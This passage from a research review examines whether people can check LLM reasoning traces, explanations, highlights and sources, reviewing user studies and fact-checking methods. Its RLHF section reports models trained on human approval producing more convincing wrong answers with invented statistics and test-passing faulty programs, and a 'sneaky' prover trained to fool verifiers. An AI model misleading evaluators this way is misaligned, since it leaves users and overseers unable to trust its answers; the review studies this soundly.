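Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed both the text and the layout. Every step repeats the goal, premises and partial result that the reader needs to check it. A step in the Hubble trace might read "Goal: find the years since launch. Premise: Hubble launched in 1992. Result: 2025 − 1992 = 33." Clicking a premise highlights the steps connected to it. If the reader corrects a step, the model keeps the earlier steps and rewrites the later ones.

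Schröppel tested this with 80 online participants. 37 of them saw the new format, and 43 saw an ordinary trace. Each participant checked four of Llama 3.3 70B's answers to school mathematics problems, two right and two wrong. The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes rather than planted ones.

| | Self-contained steps | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
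| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers successfully corrected | 36% | 60% |

The new format scored significantly higher for ease of use and usefulness. It scored lower on both performance measures, but neither difference was significant.

The correction figures cover only participants who recognised at least one wrong answer as wrong. These were 13 of the 37 who saw self-contained steps and 24 of the 43 who saw ordinary traces, so the detection rate was at most 35% in the first group and at most 56% in the second. Participants rated the self-contained steps as more useful but may have noticed fewer errors with them, though the difference in detection could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

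Length may be part of the reason. The self-contained traces were about three times as long as the ordinary ones, partly because they included hidden formatting tags and repeated the context in each step. Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefit of clearer steps. This fits the poor results for plans in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. But the two groups saw solutions from different prompts, so one group may also have had mistakes that were easier to find.

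Both groups did much worse than the students who looked for planted errors in the same kind of school mathematics. Llama 3.3 70B solves about 95% of these problems, so the ones it gets wrong are probably unusual or easy to misread, which may make its mistakes hard for readers to spot. A layout that helps people find a planted arithmetic error may not help them find errors like these.

### Overviews of long traces

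The traces in these experiments are short enough to read in a minute or two. Reasoning models produce much longer traces, and readers may not know where to look in them. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide a trace from the model DeepSeek-R1 into four phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. The reader sees a one-sentence summary of each phase and can open the phase to see its parts, then open a part to read the original text. The tool can show the phases as blocks that fill the screen or on a timeline.

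Eighteen participants each worked through traces for three different problems, one in each of these layouts and one as raw text. The visual layouts helped participants understand what the model had done. Their summaries of the model's strategy, scored from 0 to 2 for quality, had a median of 1.5 with either visual layout and 1.0 with raw text. Participants reported significantly less effort with the blocks than with raw text. With the visual layouts, they were also much better at estimating how much of the trace consisted of checking, but those layouts displayed that figure.

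Participants judged the final answer about equally well with all three layouts. Seventeen of the 18 were correct with raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy, which left little room for improvement. One asked only for the number of years between 1410 and 1422. The experiment shows that an overview helps people follow a long trace, but not whether it helps them find errors, because no task asked them to find a wrong step.

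An overview could still save time in an error search. Checking and refinement made up about 65% of the steps in the mathematics trace and about 88% in the reading-comprehension trace. One participant noticed that the model had already solved each problem by the end of its second phase. A reader who sees this can concentrate on the part that contains the solution. However, readers may stop at the summaries, which another model wrote and which may leave out the faulty step. Felder and colleagues reduce this risk by linking each summary to the original text, but this helps only if the reader opens it.

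Long traces may also call for a different kind of diagram. Felder and colleagues first tried a graph of linked nodes, but dropped it after a trial with four experts. In dense traces the links crossed, and the graph had no advantage over a clear reading order. The successful graph in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues showed only a few steps. Chen and colleagues combine a graph with a view that joins related steps by arcs.

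### Highlighted source facts

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) prompts a model to mark the key facts in a question and then mark the same facts where its answer uses them. The interface shows each matching pair in the same colour, so a reader can see where a number or condition in the answer came from.

In the test of the highlights, 63 students each judged ten answers to mathematics or reading-comprehension questions, with a limit of two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights and the other saw identical text without them, so this design isolates the effect of layout better than any of the others.

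| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 s | 62.4 s |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights were about a quarter faster and more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their false-alarm rate fell from 21% to 16%, but their detection rate fell much further, which narrowed the gap between the two rates from 51 percentage points to 39.

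The evidence that highlights reduce error detection is also stronger than the evidence that they reduce false alarms. If the reported standard deviations describe differences between students, and the two groups were about equal in size, only the drop in detection is statistically significant. On a balanced set, average accuracy fell from 75.5% to 69.7% with highlights, although the paper's introduction lists improved speed and accuracy among its findings. The abstract does warn that highlights tend to fool users when the model is wrong.

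Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights should still raise accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. Let *q* be the share of answers that are right. Highlights add 5.7 points of accuracy on right answers and take away 17.4 points on wrong ones, so overall accuracy improves if

$$5.7q > 17.4(1-q)$$

This holds when *q* is above about 75%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, 1,000 answers would give these results:

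| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 45 | 28 |
| Right answers rejected | 140 | 191 |

Overall accuracy would rise from about 78% to 82%. Readers would reject 51 fewer right answers but accept 17 more wrong ones. The change is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does less than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is probably not the case for a drug dose or a legal citation.

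A highlight shows that a fact appears in the question, but not that the model used it correctly or took every relevant fact into account. Readers may treat the colour as a sign that someone has already checked the step.

The layouts that Zhou and colleagues tested also use colour, yet students caught more errors with them. This could be because those students had no time limit, or because they had a summary of the problem and controls for moving through the steps. Nine in ten of the solutions they saw were also wrong, which may have kept them suspicious regardless of the colours. The balanced test is a better guide to the effect of highlights, but the effect of the other features remains uncertain until someone tests them on a balanced set too.

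### What readers prefer

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and decompositions even though plain steps support checking better, but the participants' votes barely support the claimed preference. Asked which format was most helpful overall, 13 of the 50 participants chose plans, 11 chose plain steps and 11 chose decomposition. Across eight more specific questions, plain steps received the most votes (91), followed by plans (87) and decomposition (83).

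Participants' opinions of some formats matched their performance fairly well. Sixteen said plain steps made errors easiest to detect, and 9 chose decomposition. For seeing where the reasoning went wrong, 13 preferred decomposition and 10 preferred plain steps. People located errors best in these two formats. The clearest mismatch was for plans, which received the most votes for giving confidence in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, although participants found the faulty step in only half of the flawed plans.

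In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, ratings and results agreed better. The graph got the highest ratings for understanding and for finding errors, and students who used it also did best. But students found the code layout most engaging, and interactive text got the highest rating for studying mathematics in future. Each student saw only one layout, so none chose between layouts, although the paper describes the ratings as showing that users prefer interactive ones. Schröppel's participants also saw only one layout each.

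When Felder and colleagues had 18 participants compare visual layouts of a model's reasoning with raw text, 17 preferred one of the visual layouts. The median usefulness rating was 8 out of 10 for the visual layouts and 4 for raw text. Several participants said that the structure made them more confident in their own answers, but their judgements of whether the model was right were no more accurate than with raw text.

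## How explanations lead readers to accept wrong answers

In several of the layout experiments, readers felt more confident but judged answers no better. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations often fail to improve people's decisions because they help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Explanations that don't allow this can still make an answer sound right, and people who see them tend to accept more of the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

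### When an explanation allows verification

Suppose an AI says that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Someone who gets only this answer must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, they can check whether it runs through a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take extremely long but checking one is quick. Even in the maze, checking the path can confirm the AI's answer but can't disprove it. If the path runs through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may be another path, and the person has to solve the maze to find out.

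A small change in the question can make the same explanation useless. If the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. The trace about the New York Yankees had a similar weakness.

The type of explanation matters less than whether readers can use it to verify the answer. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence naming Ulm is enough, provided it comes from a source they trust. Highlighted praise in a film review can't establish that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

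Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether people working with an AI did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. They did in five cases, and in all five the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They did not in 21 cases, and in those none of the explanations let people do this. In the other three, people did just as well by this measure when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

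The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. It can also be hard to tell whether an explanation allows verification. They count a written rationale for questions about a long document as verifiable in one study, where it was interactive, but as unverifiable in another. Many of the failures also came from tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where no explanation could show which answer was correct.

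### The cost of checking

People may skip a check that takes too much effort, even when they could do it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort and benefits of doing the task themselves against those of relying on the AI. In five maze studies with 731 participants, the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. The paper suggests that explanations in some earlier studies failed to reduce overreliance because they didn't make checking easy enough.

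A simplified version of this choice shows how an explanation can help or harm. Let *p* be the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, *D* the chance that a check would expose the error, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is then worthwhile if

$$pDL > c$$

For the Hubble question, a link to the launch record would lower *c* and raise *D*. A fluent but unsourced paragraph about the launch would do neither, but it could lower *p*, giving the reader less reason to check even though the chance of an error was the same.

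### False trust in hard science problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on people who knew the basics of a subject but probably couldn't work out the answer. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight wrongly. There were 25 people in each of five conditions:

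- **Answer only:** the problem and R1's answer.
- **Trace:** R1's full reasoning trace as well.
- **Summary:** a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini, in under 250 words.
- **One-sided explanation:** a post-hoc explanation in which another DeepSeek model argues that the answer is correct.
- **Two-sided explanation:** arguments from the same model for and against the answer.

Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Someone who accepted every answer would average 12.5 cents per problem, and few people would solve an entrance-exam problem to earn at most another 12.5 cents on average.

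Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
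| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

In the paper's results, people who saw a trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. They separated right from wrong about as well as people who saw two-sided explanations, which argue for and against the answer. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points. The paper concludes that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but these figures don't support that conclusion for traces.

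False trust was highest when participants saw the answer alone, although Palod and colleagues also state that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased it compared with the answer alone. They acknowledge the actual result in a footnote and suggest that participants knew too little to judge a bare answer. That is probably true, but it implies that the explanations gave participants useful information.

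The sample is too small to rank the explanations. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, which gives a margin of error of 9 or 10 points even if the judgements are independent. The drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% with the answer alone to 46.9% with two-sided explanations, could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.31). So could the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations (p ≈ 0.12). The rise in right answers accepted with traces is more convincing (p ≈ 0.03), but it is one of several comparisons. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each person judged eight problems, four of which were the same for everyone.

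Like precision, false trust depends on how common errors are. It also ignores right answers that people reject. For a model that is right nine times in ten, these rates would give the following results over 1,000 answers:

| | Trace | Two-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 54 | 47 |
| Right answers rejected | 225 | 291 |
| False trust | 7.4% | 7.1% |

The two-sided explanation has slightly lower false trust, but readers would reject 66 more right answers to avoid seven wrong ones.

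Participants' sense of being helped was a poor guide to whether they judged correctly. In 83% of cases, they said that a one-sided explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for traces. Those who found a trace helpful accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. People may have called a trace helpful because they already agreed with the answer, so this doesn't show that feeling helped caused the mistakes.

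Accuracy also varied with whether participants thought they could solve the problem themselves. When they said they couldn't, they judged most accurately with a trace (58.9%), and two-sided explanations came third (56.7%). When they thought they might solve it given more time, they did best with two-sided explanations (64.0%). When they said they knew the answer at once, they did best with no explanation (80.0%) and much worse with a trace (63.6%). This last group is probably small, but reading a long trace could plausibly lead people to abandon a correct judgement.

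Two-sided explanations may work more by raising doubt than by helping readers verify the answer. In one example, R1 had evaluated an integral correctly. The case against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as mishandling a substitution or forgetting a factor of one half, but didn't show that R1 had made any of them. A reader who can't do the integral learns from this list that mistakes are easy to make, but still can't tell whether the answer is correct.

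### Explanations or source passages

People who check everyday facts can often read a source instead of an explanation. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. In the study, 80 online workers, 16 in each of five conditions, each judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had used Wikipedia to make claims that would fool other people.

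One group of participants saw ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. A second saw a short explanation from ChatGPT, which had received the same paragraphs and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. A third saw ChatGPT's arguments both for and against the claim, and a fourth saw the paragraphs along with the explanation shown to the second group.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
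|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all claims, readers were right 74% of the time with explanations, 73% with passages, and 59% with only the claim. Explanations took about one minute per claim and passages two and a half, but the similar average accuracy doesn't show how often readers followed a wrong explanation. Their 74% with explanations was also slightly below ChatGPT's own 78%, so copying its verdict would have worked about as well.

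When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation denied that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then confirmed both facts.

Two-sided explanations made people less likely to follow ChatGPT's mistakes, but people then had to decide which side to believe. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT argued for the claim by repeating that he ranked third, and against it by stating, correctly, that he ranked fifth. Both arguments cited Wikipedia. A fabricated rank can easily sound as convincing as a real one, yet 42% of the reasons participants gave were based on which side seemed stronger.

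Compared with ordinary explanations, two-sided ones gained 21 points of accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong and lost 14 when it was right. If *q* is the share of verdicts that are right, the two-sided version has higher overall accuracy only if

$$21(1-q) > 14q$$

This holds when *q* is below 60%. The same calculation for one-sided and two-sided explanations in the experiment by Palod and colleagues gives about 64%. A test in which half the answers are wrong therefore favours two-sided explanations. For a model that is right 90% of the time, they would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least five or six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true of medical advice but probably not of trivia.

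Adding passages to an explanation did not clearly help. The paper's introduction says that this significantly reduced over-reliance, but accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong rose only from 35% to 43%, and the paper's own test found no significant difference (p = 0.15). Readers who saw both the explanation and the passages spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, yet they were less accurate on ChatGPT's mistakes than readers who saw only the passages (43% versus 54%). With 16 people per group, this gap could be chance, but it would also be expected if a confident verdict influences how people read the evidence.

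### Links and visible contradictions

The experiment by Si and colleagues showed people the passages on the screen, whereas chatbots more often give links that people have to open. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each. Every question had two possible answers and came with an AI's answer. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

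| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot study, so the wrong answers were tempting, and people who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

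Participants were also about equally satisfied with explanations for right and wrong answers, rating the justification 5.52 and 5.51 respectively on a seven-point scale. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 65% wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it came with one. An explanation can therefore stop people from asking a question that would have exposed the error.

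Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people opened at least one on only 26% of the occasions when they could. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they didn't. Opening a source may not explain the whole difference, because careful people probably do it more. Most of those who opened one still answered incorrectly, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. In a smaller study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, the click rate was 64%, so people may check more when someone is watching.

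Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Readers could catch this error from the explanation alone. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

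Contradictions helped, but most people still accepted the answer. When Park and colleagues asked readers whether a trace contained an error, 69% of those who saw a contradiction said yes. The tasks are very different, but people who just want an answer may not check an explanation as closely as people told to look for mistakes.

The results of the three experiments are more consistent than their headlines suggest. The table shows how many percentage points an explanation added to acceptance. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the comparison group saw no verdict, so acceptance means agreeing with the verdict ChatGPT gave in its explanation.

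| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace (Palod and colleagues) | +14.6 | −0.2 |
| One-sided explanation (Palod and colleagues) | +13.6 | +3.8 |
| Explanation (Si and colleagues) | +26 | +14 |
| Explanation without sources (Kim and colleagues) | +11.0 | +4.6 |

Acceptance of right answers rose more than acceptance of wrong ones in every row. None of these differences is statistically clear by itself, but together they suggest that explanations inform readers a little as well as persuade them. However, the coloured highlights that Nguyen and colleagues tested made readers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

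Some of the information probably comes from visible flaws, such as the contradictions about Hughes and Brazil. If so, that information could disappear as models learn to write wrong answers without obvious flaws.

### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

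Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model to win human approval makes its errors harder to catch. For questions about long passages, they trained one model on ratings collected for that task and another on general ratings of chatbots. For programming, they rewarded a model when its program passed the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval. They hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

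| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the models hardly became more accurate. Before training, a model's argument for a wrong answer often had obvious flaws, such as supporting choice A at first and choice B at the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the invented evidence looked more relevant. In one case, the model backed a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The incorrect programs became harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote.

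These results warrant caution. Evaluators had only three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 12 minutes to read at 300 words a minute. Evaluators therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The models were also small, even for 2024.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make a more serious criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found major bugs in the code that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the three setups, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claims. The other two setups still need to be corrected and rerun. The human judgements still suggest that a model's wrong answers can become much more convincing, but the experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF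 has this effect.

Regardless of this experiment's results, raters can reward only the correctness they can see, so training a model on their approval doesn't penalize errors they consistently miss.

### Training for solutions people can check

Developers can also reward a model for solutions that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, to score how likely each solution was to be correct. They trained the prover in two roles and rewarded it in both for solutions that the verifier scored highly. Those solutions had to be correct in the "helpful" role and wrong in the "sneaky" role.

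The training went in rounds. A new verifier learned from the solutions of earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, and then the prover learned to convince the new verifier. In the ideal outcome, the verifier's score *v* for a solution *z* to a problem *x* would meet two conditions:

$$v(x,z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for every solution from the helpful prover, all of them correct} \\ 0 & \text{for every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind} \end{cases}$$

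The first condition is called completeness and the second soundness. Real models can only approximate them.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. When the prover, the model that wrote the solutions, was trained only to get correct answers, people became slower and less accurate at judging its work. It started to solve each problem in several ways, and later in training its text became largely unintelligible. With prover-verifier training, people became faster and more accurate from round to round.

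By the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the model before training. The method therefore mainly prevented a loss of legibility while the model got better at mathematics. The prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard for people to check.

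The sneaky prover shows the risk of the same technique. In one late example, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pay $100 instead of $75. The steps after the division follow correctly from the wrong result. People seemed to get worse at judging such solutions over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with ten participants who saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have been tired.

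Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver is trained only to get correct answers. The translator rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, while a single prover trained in the style of Kirchner and colleagues got 22.3%. These were small, old models, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They point out that their single prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its poor score.

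The translator explains an answer the solver has already produced, so it must present that answer even when it is wrong. Kim and Lee therefore reversed the reward for wrong answers during training, penalizing the translator when it made one unusually convincing. In use, wrong answers are not labeled, so this protection works only if the translator has learned to show weak points in a solution without such a label.

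More recent work replaces the small verifier with formal logic. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models to write their reasoning as statements that the program Z3 can check, and to repair them when the check fails. Persuasive prose doesn't affect the check, but Z3 takes the stated premises as given. If a model enters Hubble's launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, Z3 will still confirm that 33 years had passed by 2025.

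## Checking whether a fact is true and whether it applies

Z3 accepts 1992 as Hubble's launch year because nothing in the trace contradicts it. A reader who doesn't know that Hubble launched in 1990 can't catch the error from the trace either, because the subtraction is valid with either year and both years are equally plausible. That reader has to look outside the trace.

### How to check a claim

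A careful check has five steps:

1. Isolate the claim. "Hubble launched in 1992, so 33 years had passed by 2025" contains a date and an inference, and only the date needs a source.
2. Make the claim self-contained. If the trace reads "it launched in 1992", write "The Hubble Space Telescope launched in 1992", so that someone who hasn't seen the trace could check it.
3. Find independent evidence. Search for the date of Hubble's launch without typing 1992, because a search for the model's own wording may favour pages that share its mistake.
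4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unknown. A launch record that gives April 1990 contradicts the claim.
5. Ask whether the fact fits the case. "Astronauts repaired Hubble in 1993" is true, but it can't answer a question about the launch.

The tool that Chen and colleagues built automates much of the search for evidence, but a person can follow the same steps by hand.

The third step is easy to get wrong, because a second source may only repeat the first. Asking the same model again is a weak test. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) reports on six open models trained with rewards for correct final answers, whatever the trace contained. After training, the models were more likely to choose false facts from their own rewarded traces in multiple-choice questions. The increase averaged 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2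 for false facts from questions outside the training. It was about as large for false facts that the model had withdrawn later in the same trace. The effect is modest, but it shows that a model can repeat a falsehood without any new evidence for it.

Even a respected legal database can contain a case that a language model made up. In 2023, a New York judge fined lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and attached one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to the ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main US legal research platforms, Westlaw and Lexis, then added the full text of the fake case, with links to other fake cases it cited. They removed the text within a few days, but until then a lawyer who looked up the case might have found it there.

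A near match is not support either. The real case *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings* is unrelated to the invented one. Some invented case names also come with the volume and page number of a real but unrelated case, so a checker has to confirm that the name, volume and page number all belong to the same case.

### When a search finds nothing

How much a failed search reveals depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let *t* be the probability that a claim is true before the search, and *s* the chance that the search finds support for the claim if it is true. If the search never finds support for a false claim, the probability that the claim is true after a failed search is

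$$\frac{t(1-s)}{t(1-s) + (1-t)}$$

Suppose that *t*, the probability that a claim is true before the search, is 80%. A search of a full legal database should almost always find a US Supreme Court decision that exists, so *s*, the probability that the search finds a true claim, might be 99%. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the decision exists drops to about 4%. For the birthplace of a minor athlete, *s* might be only 50%. If that search finds nothing, the probability that the claim is true drops to 67%, so it is still more likely true than false.

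"Unknown" is the right label for the athlete's birthplace. To mark it "contradicted", the checker would need a source that gives a different birthplace. About half of the unsupported steps that Jacovi and colleagues examined in REVEAL were true.

### False facts in traces and wrong answers

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models ignore false facts when answering, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sets of 1,000 short factual questions. The model produced 100 reasoning traces for each question. A language model then extracted the facts from each trace, leaving out anything that restated the question or gave away the answer.

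Gemini checked each fact separately with web search, and could abstain if the evidence was insufficient. When people reviewed a small sample of the facts it had marked correct or incorrect, they found almost no mistakes. Gekhman and colleagues dropped traces that contained no facts or whose facts the checker couldn't settle. These are the shares of the remaining traces that ended in a correct answer:

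| Question set | No false fact | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

The gaps are large, but they don't show that false facts cause wrong answers. A model that knows little about a subject will probably get both the surrounding facts and the answer wrong. Suppose that an easy question and a hard one each have 100 traces, and that false facts have no effect on the answers:

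| | Clean traces | Correct | Traces with a false fact | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Hard question | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| Both | 100 | 73 (73%) | 100 | 17 (17%) |

The combined figures differ by 56 points, entirely because most of the clean traces belong to the easy question.

To deal with this, Gekhman and colleagues compared clean and flawed traces of the same question. They used only questions with at least ten traces of each kind and excluded those the model always or never answered correctly. For each question, they plotted the share of correct answers among flawed traces against the share among clean ones, then fitted a line. The slope should be about 1 if false facts made no difference, but it was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If the line passes close to the origin, a question answered correctly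 in half of its clean traces would be answered correctly in 42% or 43% of its flawed ones.

This suggests that difficulty explains much of the original gap but not all of it. The slope is not conclusive, because some of the shares come from as few as ten traces, and random error in the clean shares flattens the line even if false facts have no effect. The average difference between the two shares would be easier to interpret. Comparing traces of the same question also can't rule out a common cause, such as the model confusing two people with similar names in one trace and then getting both a date and the answer wrong.

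Some evidence suggests that the facts in a trace affect the answer. The model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but succeeded when given the facts from its own trace, including the first nine kings. The text of a trace can also help regardless of its content. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model answered 20.6% of questions correctly without reasoning and 26.2% with repetitions of "Let me think." in place of its trace. A model may therefore benefit from a trace whose facts are wrong.

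Gekhman and colleagues also simulated selecting better reasoning traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, 27.9% of answers were correct with ordinary sampling, 30.2% with traces that mentioned any facts, and 31.3% with traces that mentioned only correct facts. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. Checking that the facts were correct therefore added only 1.1 and 1.4 points over selecting any traces that mentioned facts.

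For a short factual question, it makes more sense to check the answer itself than the facts in the reasoning behind it. On SimpleQA-Verified, nearly 59% of the reasoning traces with no false fact still ended in a wrong answer. A trace can also contain a false fact and reach the right answer. In an example from Atmakuru and Goyal, a model places Mount Everest in Arizona and gives its height as 3,000 metres, then takes this back and correctly names Everest as the answer. GPT-4.1 mini labelled between 27% and 55% of the sentences in their traces as containing a false fact, depending on which of six models produced them. Some of these were guesses that the model later rejected, so the figures overstate how many false facts the models accepted.

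### What search results do for readers

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether evidence helps people recognise false answers. In this follow-up to the experiment with warnings, 560 people each rated nine answers from language models from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). One group saw only the question and answer, a second also saw the top three Google results for the question, and a third had to run a search themselves, with a query already typed in that they could edit.

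| Average accuracy rating | No results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucinations | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucinations | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results lowered people's ratings of false answers by about the same amount whether people were given the results or searched for themselves. Only those who searched for themselves gave genuine answers higher ratings. The search results were equally relevant and accurate in both groups, so Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI system supplies evidence for its own answer.

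The improvement is real but limited. About 91% of the searches returned at least one correct answer, yet people still rated minor hallucinations above the middle of the scale. Some of these hallucinations may have deserved a middling rating because they can be partly true. Average ratings also don't show how many people caught each error.

People who searched had to upload a screenshot of the results, so the experiment shows the effect of searching when it is required. Kim and colleagues found that people opened a source only about a quarter of the times they could. Developers may also have little incentive to encourage searching, because both groups with search results rated the system lower (about 3.3 out of 5) than people without them did (3.55).

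### Source text compared with a model's explanation

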